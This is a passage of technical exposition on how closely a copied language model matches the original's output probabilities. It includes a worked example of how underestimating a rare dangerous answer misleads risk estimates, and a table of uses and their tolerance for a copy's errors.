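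The same copy would greatly underestimate the risk of the dangerous answer. If a service receives a million of these requests a day, the original will give that answer about once a day, but someone relying on the copy's probability would expect it once in 1,000 days. Measuring the original's rate to within about 10% by sampling would take about 100 million answers. If the copy instead made the answer 1,000 times too likely, someone relying on it would expect 1,000 cases a day, yet the copy's average KL divergence would rise by only about 0.0014 bits per answer.

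| Use | Access needed | Tolerance for a copy's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answering, writing, coding, making training data | Samples from the copy | High, if the text is good enough for the purpose |
| Lossless compression | Any good evaluator, the same for sender and receiver | High: errors cost extra bits, but the two sides must agree almost exactly |
| Detecting machine-written text | Any good evaluator, preferably one close to the source | Moderate: unrelated models often work, but a poor match can weaken detection |
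| Testing for training data | The original's probabilities for the text, or many samples | Very low: the signal is faint and a copy may lack it |
| Ranking fixed answers | Any good evaluator to find a good answer; the original's probabilities to predict its choice | Low when the original's choice is close |
| Speculative decoding | The copy's probabilities and the original's | High: errors cost only speed |
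| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | The reference model's probabilities for newly written answers | No error if the copy is its own reference; otherwise errors change what the model learns |
| Estimating very rare behaviour | The original's probabilities or internals, or a great many samples | Very low: a probability that is off by a factor of 1,000 gives a risk estimate that is off by the same factor |
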